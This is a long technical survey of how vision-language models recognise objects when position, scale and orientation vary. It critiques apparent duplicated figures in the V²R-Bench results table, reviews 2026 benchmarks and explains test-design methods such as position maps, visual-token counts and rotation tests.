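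It is also risky to compare the columns with each other, because the position images may contain smaller objects than the scale images. LLaVA-1.5 named 5.6% of objects when position varied and 17.4% when scale varied, but this doesn't necessarily mean that moving an object does more harm than shrinking it. The paper's heatmaps for LLaVA divide the frame into 3 × 3 cells for objects a third as wide as the frame, 5 × 5 for a fifth and 10 × 10 for a tenth. If every size fills its own grid in this way, the six sizes need 4 + 9 + 25 + 100 + 225 + 400 = 763 positions per object. In 95% of those positions the object is a tenth of the frame's width or smaller, so the average across them would mostly measure how well the model recognises small objects.

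Scoring could account for much of the rest, because the object prompt is open-ended and the paper gives no rule for deciding whether an answer matches. In one of the paper's examples, a model shown a fish writes that the image "features a blue sky with a flying bird". That answer is wrong under any rule, but a strict string comparison would also reject the correct answer "The image features a fish".

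Kisel and colleagues measured how much such choices affect scores. When they gave LLaVA-OneVision the full list of ImageNet classes and rejected any answer outside it, the model scored 43.4%. Mapping those answers to the nearest class instead raised the score to 52.7%. The same change raised GPT-4o's score by only one point and InternVL3.5's by 0.2 points, so a strict rule can lower some models' scores far more than others'.

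The main text refers to 90 classes but the appendix to ten objects, which adds to the uncertainty. The appendix connects the 90 classes to the linear probe, a separate experiment on the models' internal features. Ten objects in nine positions would make 90 classes, but Fan and colleagues don't say they got the number this way. If there were only ten objects, rejecting "Shiba Inu" as an answer for the shiba dog could lower a model's score by ten points.

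### Repeated numbers in the table

InternVL-Mono and Llama 3.2 11B have identical accuracy in all eight columns, four for objects and four for arrows. The match appears in both the April 2025 preprint and the version published at ACL that summer. One duplicated row could be a copying mistake, but the table has wider regularities:

- Thirteen of the 21 models have exactly the same accuracy under orientation as under context, for both objects and arrows. Two more differ in a single digit.
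- Nine models gain exactly 0.8 points on objects and 2.5 on arrows between the position and orientation columns. They come from six model families and range from 2 to 90 billion parameters.
- The same nine gain between 11.6 and 12.0 points on objects from position to scale.
- Qwen2-VL-7B and Molmo-7B-D share seven of their eight robustness scores, although Molmo named more than four times as many objects when position varied.

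Separate measurements of different models would rarely line up like this. The numbers alone can't show whether the cause is a copying error, estimated values or something else, and the paper doesn't mention the pattern.

A second table also conflicts with the main one. It gives LLaVA-1.5 an object accuracy of 1.83% in the middle of the image and 1.89% around it. An average over all positions should lie between those two figures, but the main table has 5.6%. The two tables might use different sets of images, though the paper doesn't say so.

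These problems also weaken the claim that larger models of the same design are more robust. The table has only two pairs of models that differ mainly in size, and one of them includes the duplicated Llama 3.2 11B. In the other pair, the larger H2OVL model had the higher robustness score but named 6.3% of objects when context varied, compared with 17.3% for the smaller one.

Some of the results probably hold. GPT-4o and Molmo-7B-D beat most of the other models by margins too large for a small error to reverse, and neither belongs to the group of nine. GPT-4o also misread at least a fifth of the arrows even when given the eight possible answers, and the ambiguity over object names can't explain that. The experiment needs to be rerun to establish the exact object accuracies, the ranking of the models in the middle and whether variation caused the failures. The rerun should start with the missing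 base images, which should show ten objects, each large, upright and centred on a plain background, and come with a published list of accepted names.

### What has improved by 2026

Large vision-language models now make few errors when naming familiar objects in easy conditions. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2025: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four Qwen models. Each model saw an upright picture together with a copy turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and chose the main object from seven options. All six were right on 100% of photographs and at least 94.5% of sketches.

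This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the upright original was always in view and the model could name the object from that image alone. Naming an object also doesn't imply much understanding of the rotation. Qwen3-VL-8B named every photographed object but scored 50.3%, no better than guessing, when asked whether rotating the first image could produce the second.

The same study tested size with letters. Models saw a full-size character and another shrunk to between 90% and 10% of its original scale, and had to say whether the two were the same. On printed English letters, all six models scored at least 98.8% across the four scales. Even if every error had come at the smallest scale, accuracy there would have been about 95%. On handwritten characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare, accuracy fell to between 74% and 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. Small size therefore seems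 to do little harm when the shape is very familiar and the model has a large copy to compare it with.

Newer models have made large gains on some harder questions. For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, keeping only those that three annotators all answered correctly. GPT-5.6-Sol solved 28% of the line-tracing questions and GPT-6-Astra solved 84%. On the questions labelled basic recognition, they scored 30% and 90%, but the percentages suggest there were only ten such questions.

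### What still fails

GPT-6-Astra had the best overall score, 65.6%, in Su and colleagues' November 2026 results. It answered only 27.5% of the counting questions correctly, and no other model did better on them. It also got some plain naming questions wrong. When shown a panda hidden in zigzag stripes, it answered "cat" twice and "tiger" once.

The 65.6% is hard to interpret because one design choice lowers it and another raises it. The researchers removed questions that models had already mastered, which makes the models look worse than they would on a random sample of easy questions. But they also gave each model three attempts at each question and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. A model with a 30% chance of success on every attempt would score $1 - 0.7^3 = 66\%$. GPT-6-Astra also joined the comparison in a later update, so the filtering may have lowered the older models'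 scores more than its own.

Other tests from 2026 leave little doubt that some elementary visual skills are still poor:

- *BabyVision* (2026) tests skills that children develop before language, such as visual tracking and telling similar shapes apart. In January, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best model at 49.7%, while people scored 94.1%.
- *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 items that require scanning an image or following something through it. In July, GPT-5.5 solved nine and Claude Fable 5 three, while three people averaged 96.1%. With so few items, GPT-5.5's true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 19%, but the gap to people is enormous.
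- *GestaltBench* (2026) asks for a figure that emerges only when the viewer combines many local cues. The best of 11 models recognised 29.7% and seven people 66.4%. Models scored 74 to 81% on the control items, so they could do much of what the test requires apart from the combining.

Models don't fail every test of visual grouping. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.825 (interval 0.74 to 0.91), while people scored 0.719. Grouping covers several abilities, and the result depends on which one a test measures.

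None of these studies answers the question that V²R-Bench raised. Counting rings and finding a hidden panda are harder than naming a plainly visible cat in a corner, so failures on those tasks don't show that models struggle to name the cat. Qiu and colleagues' naming test comes closer, but it never showed the turned object alone, and it included no Claude model. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the V²R-Bench object and arrow tasks on the GPT, Gemini and Claude models of 2026. GPT-4o's 30% is therefore a doubtful result about a 2024 model and shouldn't be used to estimate what current models can do.

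### Why ordinary benchmarks miss these failures

A benchmark of ordinary photographs contains few of the difficult cases. Suppose a model recognises 95% of upright objects but only 50% of rotated ones, and 3% of the photographs show a rotated object. Its overall accuracy is $0.97 \times 95 + 0.03 \times 50 = 93.7\%$. This is only 1.3 points below its accuracy on upright objects, so a reader who saw only the total would not suspect the weakness.

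The background can also hide a failure. If nearly every fish in the test set is in water, a model can use the water to choose "fish" without recognising the animal, and the benchmark counts the answer as correct. The same reliance on the background caused an error when the setting was misleading and the fish was identified as a flying bird.

Averages also hide weaknesses in skills that the benchmark does test. Su and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a total of 131 counting questions, less than 5% of the benchmark. If GPT-6-Astra had solved all of them instead of 27.5%, its overall score would have been only 3.3 points higher. Averaging over the details of a single image has a similar effect. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), which breaks image descriptions into more than 10,000 separate checks, found that models often pass individual checks but fail when several must hold together. For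 example, if a model has an independent 95% chance of getting each detail right, it will get all 20 details right in only 36% of descriptions.

Saxena and colleagues found, across 15 models including GPT-5.4-mini, that how bad a change looks is a poor guide to the harm it does, so looking through the images for likely trouble is of limited use. A more reliable method is to label every image and split the score by label. *ImageNet X Understanding Model Mistakes with Factor of Variation Annotations* (2023) did this for ImageNet's validation set, using human labels for factors such as pose, size, colour and lighting. This can show, for instance, that a model does worse on unusual poses. But an object in an unusual pose may also be small or badly lit, so testers still have to change only the pose to find out whether it is responsible.

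## Varying position and scale

Position is the easiest of the four properties to change on its own, because software can paste the same cutout anywhere in the frame without changing its pixels. Testing the model with the object placed across a grid of locations produces a position map, which shows the model's accuracy at each one.

### Making a position map

1. Choose one object size that fits in every cell, and keep it for the whole map.
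2. Make each cell a whole number of patches wide, measured after preprocessing, so that the object meets the patch boundaries in the same way everywhere. In LLaVA-1.5's 336-pixel input, the cells of a 3 × 3 grid are 112 pixels wide, which is exactly eight patches.
3. Paste every object into every cell on a plain background. A scene might put the object against grass in one cell and sky in another.
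4. Ask the same question about each image and calculate the accuracy for each cell.
5. Check whether the cells differ by more than chance would produce.

Testers can easily forget to check whether chance explains the differences between cells, because a map with one bright corner and one dark one looks convincing. Suppose a model is 80% accurate everywhere and the tester uses 100 different objects in each of nine cells. The standard error for each cell is 4 points, and the best and worst cells will differ by about 12 points on average. Using the same objects in every cell reduces this noise. The tester can then shuffle each object's nine results among the cells at random, recalculate the gap between the best and worst cells, and repeat this several thousand times. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, position probably matters.

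### Edges or centre

Fan and colleagues report that all seven models they compared scored higher near the edges of an image than in the middle, for both objects and arrows. They describe this as surprising because they expected vision networks to perceive the central region best.

For objects, the differences between the middle of the image and the area around it were mostly negligible. LLaVA-1.6 (2024) named 1.94% of objects in the middle and 1.95% around it, but it named so few in either area that its scores are weak evidence about position. The largest gap was 2.9 points, for Llama 3.2 11B (2024). The gaps were larger for arrows, at 1.0 to 8.7 points. Llama 3.2 11B read 27.2% of arrows in the middle and 35.9% around it. However, the paper doesn't define where the middle ends or establish that both areas contained the same mix of sizes. Llama 3.2 11B's arrow scores also conflict with the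 40.0% in the main results, and LLaVA-1.5's object scores conflict with its main result too.

The composite test by Zhu and colleagues isolates the effect of position better, because each of its 10,000 photographs appears in all nine cells of the grid. The table gives accuracy in percent, on the assumption that the paper's cell numbers run row by row from the top left.

| Model | Centre | Mean of other eight | Best cell | Worst cell |
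|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3n-E4B (2025) | 91.6 | 89.0 | Centre, 91.6 | Bottom left, 86.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B (2024) | 65.9 | 71.4 | Top middle, 77.8 | Centre and bottom left, 65.9 |
| InternVL3-8B (2025) | 81.8 | 84.3 | Top right, 87.0 | Centre, 81.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 71.8 | 72.6 | Top right, 76.2 | Bottom left, 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 81.7 | 82.6 | Bottom left, 84.2 | Top middle, 80.0 |
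| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (2025) | 81.5 | 82.0 | Top right, 82.6 | Bottom right, 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2025) | 70.4 | 70.1 | Top right, 71.6 | Bottom middle, 68.4 |

Five of the seven models did worse in the centre than elsewhere, but only LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL3 by more than a point, and Gemma3n did best in the centre. The top right was the best cell for four models, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B did best at the bottom left, which was the worst cell for its successor, Qwen3-VL-8B. With this many photographs, chance would produce a gap of only about 1.2 points between the best and worst cells, or less, because every cell uses the same photographs. LLaVA-1.6's 12-point gap is therefore certainly real, and so are most of the others, though Qwen2.5-VL-32B's 1.6-point gap is very small.

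Since the correct answer is always "yes", the scores also reflect each model's tendency to answer "yes". That could explain why Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 12 points below the 7B version on average.

Other studies find that models do better when the object is at the centre. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, all 17 CLIP-type models were 17.5 to 56 points less accurate on photographs with an off-centre object. Those photographs are a poor test of position, because the central object sits on a table or chair while the off-centre one may be under it. But when objects were pasted into a grid at fixed sizes, the two models plotted still did better at the centre at every size. The paper attributes the loss to the step that condenses all the image patches into one vector. An LVLM such as LLaVA passes on the individual patch vectors instead, so it may avoid this loss even if its encoder comes from CLIP.

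Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, tested LVLMs including LLaVA-1.5, Llama 3.2, Pixtral and several Qwen models. They placed whole benchmark images on a larger white canvas, either in the centre or at the top left, and accuracy was consistently lower at the top left. This is especially notable for models that don't resize their input, because the top-left position keeps the image's original alignment with the patch grid, which should help. The result may not apply to single objects, because each image was moved together with its background.

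Older models had trouble in other parts of the image. Zhang and colleagues placed three-digit numbers at many locations and found that four of five models from 2023 had trouble reading them on the right-hand side. Fuyu-8B did badly in the top row. Qwen-VL-Chat read nearly all the numbers correctly in most locations, but with nine other numbers in the image, its accuracy varied by 58 percentage points between locations.

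Across models, accuracy can depend on position, often by a few points and occasionally by ten or more, but neither the edge advantage nor the centre advantage generalises. A developer who places important content in the corners because of Fan and colleagues' result could easily reduce accuracy with another model, or even with the next version of the same one. None of these studies mapped accuracy by position for the GPT, Claude or Gemini models of 2026, so anyone who relies on one of those models would need to measure it themselves.

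### Describing the left side first

Position also affects the order in which models mention things. In *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Chaudhary, Goyal and colleagues (2025) joined two pictures side by side and asked models to "Describe the image". They showed each of 50 pairs in both orders, so that the more eye-catching picture appeared equally often on each side. Qwen2.5-VL-7B described the left picture first in 97% of cases.

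AIN, a model fine-tuned on Arabic, did so equally often. Chaudhary and colleagues take this as evidence that reading direction is not the main cause, since Arabic runs from right to left. The evidence is weak, because AIN's developers started from an existing model and the prompt was in English. People who write image descriptions for training data may also tend to start at the left without being told to, and a model could learn the habit from them.

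Chaudhary and colleagues used a different measure on seven models, comparing the length of their descriptions of two pictures from left to right and from right to left. InternVL2-8B (2024) wrote an average of 473 more characters when going from left to right, while GPT-5 Nano (2025) wrote only three more. On pairs of dense screenshots, such as inboxes and news pages, GPT-5 Nano's right-to-left descriptions were instead 180 characters longer. Chaudhary and colleagues interpret these differences as attention to one side or the other, but each description covers both pictures, so its total length doesn't measure how much space each picture got.

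A model that mentions the left picture first may still recognise both, so this bias is separate from the accuracy differences in a position map. But it can distort a badly designed test. If an image contains a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and the question is "What is in this image?", a short answer may include only the cat. The tester would then record a failure to recognise objects on the right. Testers can avoid this by using one object per image or asking about each object separately.

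### Where accuracy levels off

To test scale, the tester changes only the object's size and keeps its centre fixed. Fan and colleagues found that LLaVA's accuracy fell steeply as the object shrank, then levelled off at about 1/100 of the image's area, or a tenth of its width and height. They describe this as a visual acuity threshold similar to that of human sight.

The curve may have levelled off because accuracy was already close to zero. LLaVA named only about 2% of objects in the comparison of middle and surroundings, so a flat line near that level would show where the model had stopped recognising almost anything, without any special change in how it processes images. The experiment also included no sizes between a fifth and a tenth of the width, so the bend could be anywhere in that range.

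A more useful figure is the size at which the model succeeds half the time. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, estimate it by fitting an S-shaped curve to the share of correct answers at each size $h$:

$$P(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b\ln h)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are estimated from the data, and the curve crosses 50% at $h_{50} = e^{-a/b}$. For multiple-choice questions, the tester has to raise the curve's lower end to the guessing rate, because a model that can't detect the object will still get some answers right by chance.

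### Size, sharpness and patches in older models

Zhang and colleagues tested sharpness and size separately on models from 2023, and the results are now mainly of historical interest. In the sharpness test, all five models' accuracy rose steeply as the original font size increased from 4 to 8, then stopped improving. People also find the digits hard to read below size 8.

In the size test, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and Fuyu-8B gained the most from larger digits, while LLaVA-1.5 improved only a little. Qwen-VL-Chat, which had trained on a large amount of text in images, was accurate at every size, so training can remove at least part of the weakness with small digits.

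As a number moved sideways across the image, most models unexpectedly read it better when a vertical patch boundary cut through it than when it lay inside a single patch. Zhang and colleagues suggest that spreading a number over more patches helps because more visual tokens represent it. Horizontal boundaries helped only LLaVA-1.5. They may not have helped the other models because they split every digit in two and put the halves far apart in the token sequence. Alignment with the patch grid is therefore one possible reason why shifts of a few pixels change some answers.

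In ordinary photographs, scale also varies with clutter. In TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, the images with the smallest target text contained an average of 14.9 other pieces of text, compared with 7.6 in those with the largest. All seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested on this set were less accurate on small text, by 9 points for GPT-4V (2023), but some of that gap may come from the extra text. In a controlled test, adding up to nine other numbers lowered Qwen-VL-Chat's accuracy by about 10 points at font size 8 but did not lower it at size 12.

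### A share of the image, or a number of pixels

The threshold of 1/100 of the image area does not appear to be a fixed limit, because shrinking every object's share of the image barely changed accuracy in Res-Bench. Li and colleagues took images 224 pixels across and added blank borders to make them as wide as 1,344 pixels, which reduced each object's share of the width to as little as a sixth of what it had been. Accuracy went from 44.5% to 44.0%. With versions of the same images at twice the resolution, 448 pixels across, accuracy was 53.2%. The starting scores match those of Qwen2.5-VL (2025), which processes images at their own size, so each object kept the same number of pixels after padding.

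Schild and de Melo found that white padding on all sides also barely affected other models that keep an image's original size. Padding only one side, which made the image very long or very tall, lowered performance by 5 to 18%, even though it added fewer tokens. They attribute this to such proportions being rare in the training data.

Vohra and Xu measured the limit directly on models from 2026. They printed random five-character codes on plain grey canvases of four sizes, with capital letters from 4 to 128 pixels high, and drew a red ring around each code to make it easy to find. The table gives the letter height, in pixels, that each model could read half the time.

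| Model (2026) and setting | 1,024 px canvas | 2,048 px | 4,096 px | 8,000 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, native | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, native | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, default | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

Sonnet's limit was 0.41%, 0.21%, 0.16% and 0.15% of the canvas width. Anthropic's software leaves the two smaller canvases at full size, where the limit stayed at about 4 pixels, close to the size of the smallest letters in the test. It shrinks the two larger canvases to the same size, where the limit was a nearly constant share of the width. LLaVA-1.5 resizes every image to 336 pixels, so any limit it has will look like a share of the image. Fan and colleagues' figure of 1/100 is therefore best understood as a property of one model's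 input size.

Another comparison supports this. On the largest canvases, Claude's native setting keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as an older setting. If shrinking were the whole explanation, letters would have to be 1.74 times as tall under the older setting. The measured ratios on the 8,000-pixel canvas were close to this, at 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet. On the 4,096-pixel canvas the ratio was only about 1.55, so the explanation is good but incomplete.

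### Counting visual tokens

Recognition can be limited by the number of visual tokens the encoder has for an object, as well as by the number of pixels. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* describes a case where Qwen2.5-VL-7B at first failed to identify something purple in a large photograph. Encoding that region's pixels again at the same density didn't help, but enlarging them eightfold in each direction did. The enlargement added no information and only spread the region over more tokens.

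Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, express size in tokens from the start. If an object is $m$ pixels wide in the original, the resizing multiplies lengths by $s$, and each token covers $t$ pixels, then the object spans

$$S = \frac{ms}{t}$$

tokens per side. In one of their architectural drawings, 11,236 pixels wide, the symbols are 74 pixels across. Fitting the drawing into 2,500 tokens shrinks them to about 13 pixels, and with tokens of 32 pixels this gives $S = 0.40$.

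Each model received an example of a symbol and had to give the location of every copy. The symbol size at which a model found half the copies ranged from below 0.3 to 1.28 tokens per side across models, so no single threshold applies to all of them, even when size is measured in tokens. But 1.5 tokens per side was above the halfway point for every model, which makes it a convenient size for comparing inputs. The next table shows how large an object must be to span 1.5 tokens when a square image uses the model's full token budget.

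| Model | Tokens per image | Share of width | Share of area |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | 576 | 1/16 | 1/256 |
| Gemini 4 (2026) | about 1,090 | 1/22 | 1/480 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | 4,784 | 1/46 | 1/2,100 |
| GPT-6.1 (2026) | 8,192 | 1/60 | 1/3,600 |

These results suggest that a cat a tenth as wide as the image, which spans 2.4 tokens in LLaVA-1.5, is no longer a demanding test for a model that uses several thousand tokens per image. They don't predict performance on V²R-Bench objects, because finding a symbol is a different task from naming an animal. The token count is also an imperfect measure of how much detail a model receives. Vohra and Xu found that a Gemini token carries more detail on a large image than on a small one, and that Gemini 3.8 Flash behaves as if its software first shrinks images to a fixed length.

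Recognition also depends on how much other material is in the image. When Shi and colleagues packed eight tiles of a drawing into one request, keeping the symbols the same size in tokens, GPT-5.6's recall fell from 0.77 to 0.47. This helps to explain why blank padding, which contains nothing to search, does so little harm. A size limit measured with one object on a plain background will underestimate how large an object must be for the model to recognise it in a crowded street.

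A scale test should report each object's size as a share of the image, in pixels after preprocessing, and in visual tokens. It should also vary canvas size separately from object size, because all three measures rise and fall together when there is only one canvas size.

### How much resolution a question needs

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues used 1,200 questions about images at least 1,344 pixels on each side, and resized each whole image to 12 sizes between 112 and 1,344 pixels on its longer side. This makes objects smaller in pixels but keeps their share of the image the same.

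Most of the improvement came between 112 and 448 pixels. GPT-4o (2024) scored 42.3% at 112 pixels, 51.0% at 448 and 56.7% at 1,344. Qwen2.5-VL scored 36.2%, 53.2% and 59.9% at the same sizes. Accuracy sometimes fell slightly from one size to the next. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, lost two points between 1,008 and 1,120 pixels.

The type of question mattered more than the model. Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results for each type. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the line rises by about 2 points for questions about the overall scene and by about 46 for reading text. The straight line understates the early gains for text, because accuracy climbs quickly once the letters become legible and then flattens. Recognising that a picture shows a kitchen takes very few pixels, so scores on a benchmark made up of such questions will barely fall when resolution drops.

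Upscaling with DiffIR, an image-restoration model, raised accuracy by about 3 points. This was better than padding, but accuracy remained well below that on the original high-resolution images. DiffIR invents some of the plausible detail it adds, so it is unsuitable for preparing small objects for a recognition test.

### Small objects in current tests

Several tests from 2026 measure how well models handle small objects, but they rarely isolate size. In *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 18,204 questions about driving, aerial and underwater images. GPT-5.2 scored 59.0%, the best of 15 models, while people scored 82.5%. Every object covers at most 1,024 pixels, the area of a square 32 pixels wide. The images are between 260 and 4,731 pixels wide, so such a square could span an eighth of one image's width but less than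 1% of another's. Many of the questions also involve counting or locating objects, and there is no matching set with large objects, so the 23.5-point gap between GPT-5.2 and people can't be attributed to size alone.

*Four Tokens to Find Waldo* (2026) reports results for a harder search task, in which the target usually takes up no more than 0.1% of a crowded picture. A model has to give the target's location to within 5%, and a random guess would succeed at most about 1% of the time. With automated zooming, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 37.7% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 35.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 26.4%. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Gemma-4-26B, never succeeded. The pictures are full of figures that look like the target, so the task tests how models handle clutter as much as how they handle small targets.

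In their second experiment, which is closer to everyday use, Vohra and Xu asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs. When they sent the photographs unaltered, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 72.4% correctly, Qwen3.8-27B 71.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 68.1%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 50.7%, mostly because OpenAI's default setting rejected 215 of the photographs as too large. Sol scored 79.0% on the rest.

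The models could read tiny letters but were not good at these questions. In one of the three sets, the typical target was 36 pixels across, several times the height of the smallest letters that Claude and Gemini could read on most canvases. Cutting the photographs into tiles, one of the remedies for lost detail, still raised the models' accuracy on that set by 8 to 18 points. Tiling also helped on the 304 questions for which Claude had received the photograph at full size, adding 5.3 points for Sonnet and 12.2 for Haiku. Resizing had removed nothing from those photographs, so the models probably benefited from having less to search in each tile.

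The models also behaved differently when they missed a detail. Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model got right with tiles but wrong with the whole photograph. Claude and Gemini both chose "not enough detail to tell" in about half of these cases. In the rest, Claude usually gave a wrong answer with low confidence, while Gemini was always at least 70% confident. Confident wrong answers made up 5 to 9% of all these cases for the Claude models and 43 to 48% for the Gemini models. A scale test can detect this difference if it offers a "can't tell" option and records confidence, but not if it measures only accuracy.

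## Varying orientation

Researchers use the word "rotation" for four different tests, and a model can pass one and fail another with the same picture, such as one of a chair lying on its side.

| Test | Example question | What a wrong answer indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a turned object | What is this? | Failed recognition |
| Saying how an image is turned | Which way has someone turned this picture? | Failed spatial description |
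| Judging rotation between views | How far did the chair turn between these two pictures? | Failed spatial description |
| Predicting a turned view | What would this picture show upside down? | Failed spatial prediction |

Only the question "What is this?" tests recognition. If a chair has been turned counter-clockwise and a model answers "a chair, turned clockwise", it has recognised the chair but described its orientation wrongly. The lowest scores of 2025 and 2026 come from the three spatial tests, so they are poor evidence that models can't recognise turned objects.

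### Turning in the plane and in depth

Take a point on an object, with $x$ measured to the right, $y$ upwards and $z$ towards the viewer, and a camera far enough away for perspective not to matter. A clockwise turn by an angle $\theta$ in the plane of the image moves the point to

$$(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta,\; -x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta)$$

A turn in depth about the vertical axis moves it to

$$(x\cos\theta + z\sin\theta,\; y)$$

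Software can rotate a cutout of an object within the image plane, because the result depends only on the $x$ and $y$ in the picture. Rotating the object in depth gives a result that also depends on $z$, which a single picture doesn't contain, so a tester needs a 3D model or more photographs.

The formula also suggests which angles should be hardest. At 180 degrees in depth, $x$ becomes $-x$, so the object's outline is the mirror image of the original. At 90 degrees, $x$ drops out and the outline depends on the object's depth instead of its width. A bus seen from the front shares little of its outline with the same bus seen from the side. This may partly explain why all 38 classifiers that Abbas and Deny tested in 2022 did worst at 90 degrees in depth.

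Results also depend on whether the background turns with the object. Abbas and Deny found that their weaker classifiers did better when only the object turned, while the best ones did better when the whole image turned. They suggest that an upright background helped the weaker networks, while the mismatch between object and scene hurt the stronger ones. A test that rotates whole photographs could therefore rank models differently from one that rotates cutouts. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) uses both kinds of image, and crops the whole-image versions to remove the blank corners.

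Training on rotated pictures solves only part of the problem. The classifiers in Abbas and Deny's collection that were trained this way were very robust to rotation of the whole image but less so to rotation of the object alone, and software can't rotate the objects in ordinary training photographs in depth. The difficulty also depends on how unusual the views are. Someone who films a bench while walking round it records its back but rarely its underside. The 38 classifiers were on average only 5.2% less accurate on frames from videos of everyday objects filmed this way than on ordinary photographs of the same categories, compared with an average drop of 29.5% on the rendered objects.

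### Recognising a turned object

The most careful comparison with people is by Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 3D models of 51 kinds of object without a background, once upright and in 180 random orientations. They then used EfficientNet, the classifier that had done best in the 2022 study, to choose the test images. The final set had 51 upright views, 51 turned views that EfficientNet named correctly and 45 that it got wrong. (It never failed on six of the objects.)

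For each image, a person or model chose between the right label and a wrong one that EfficientNet had rated highly. Of the 24 people who took part, half first saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. Half a second of flickering noise, which interrupts visual processing, followed each image. They then answered the same questions with no time limit, taking two seconds on average. The table gives accuracy in percent, and random guessing would score 50.

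| Viewer | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 100 | 84.8 |
| GPT-4 with vision (2023) | 100 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 92.2 | 45.8 |

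The drop for the Claude and GPT models is good evidence of failed recognition, because the models named the upright objects well and the object, lighting and empty background were the same in both columns. V²R-Bench lacks this kind of baseline.

The size of the drop is less certain, because a neural network, EfficientNet, had already misclassified nearly half of the turned images. Ollikka and colleagues therefore also report results separately for the images it got wrong and the rest. GPT-4o was 18 percentage points less accurate on the images EfficientNet got wrong, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 32 points less accurate, so the selection did make the test harder for them. On the easier group, people were still almost perfect, while the best of the five classifiers scored 82%. Claude 3 Opus's below-chance score of 45.8% doesn't show that it was unable to recognise turned objects, because the wrong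 label was one that a network had ranked highly, and any answer outside the two labels counted as an error.

Gemini was the exception, with both versions close to human accuracy and Flash only 4.7 points worse on the harder group. The researchers left out a few images that Gemini's safety filter blocked, which may raise its scores slightly but can't explain a lead of about 12 points over GPT-4o. They suggest that vision-language models can use the two labels to reconsider what they see, as people can, or that Gemini had different training data. GPT-4o and Claude also had the labels, so training seems the more likely reason for Gemini's lead, but Google hasn't published enough detail to settle the question.

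People with only 40 milliseconds were about as accurate on turned objects as the classifiers. It is tempting to conclude that a classifier, which processes an image in a single pass, works like a human glance. To check, Ollikka and colleagues compared which images each got wrong, using

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which two viewers are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If two viewers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of images, and $\kappa$ will be zero. The classifiers' errors matched each other's significantly more than they matched people's. All five classifiers mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while people mostly recognised it from its overall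 shape. The reverse happened with a jellyfish that could pass for a lampshade. Ollikka and colleagues list several possible uses for the extra viewing time, such as gathering more evidence or passing signals back and forth between brain areas, but their experiment can't distinguish between them.

All these models are now out of date. The closest newer evidence is the naming test by Qiu and colleagues, in which six models from 2025 correctly named every rotated photograph, though each was shown beside an upright copy. Rerunning the original test on the current GPT, Claude and Gemini models would be cheap, since it has only 147 images and they are public. The rerun should also test naming without offering two labels, because a model that can pick "stretcher" by ruling out "matchstick" may not produce the name unprompted.

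### Saying how an image is turned

In RotBench, Niu and colleagues asked models whether a photograph was upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees counter-clockwise. A 270-degree counter-clockwise turn gives the same picture as a 90-degree clockwise turn. They tested the more expensive models only on the smaller set of 50 photographs that has human scores, not on the main set of 300. The table gives the share of correct answers on those 50 when the models answered directly. Guessing would be expected to score 0.25.

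| Viewer | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| o3 (2025) | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
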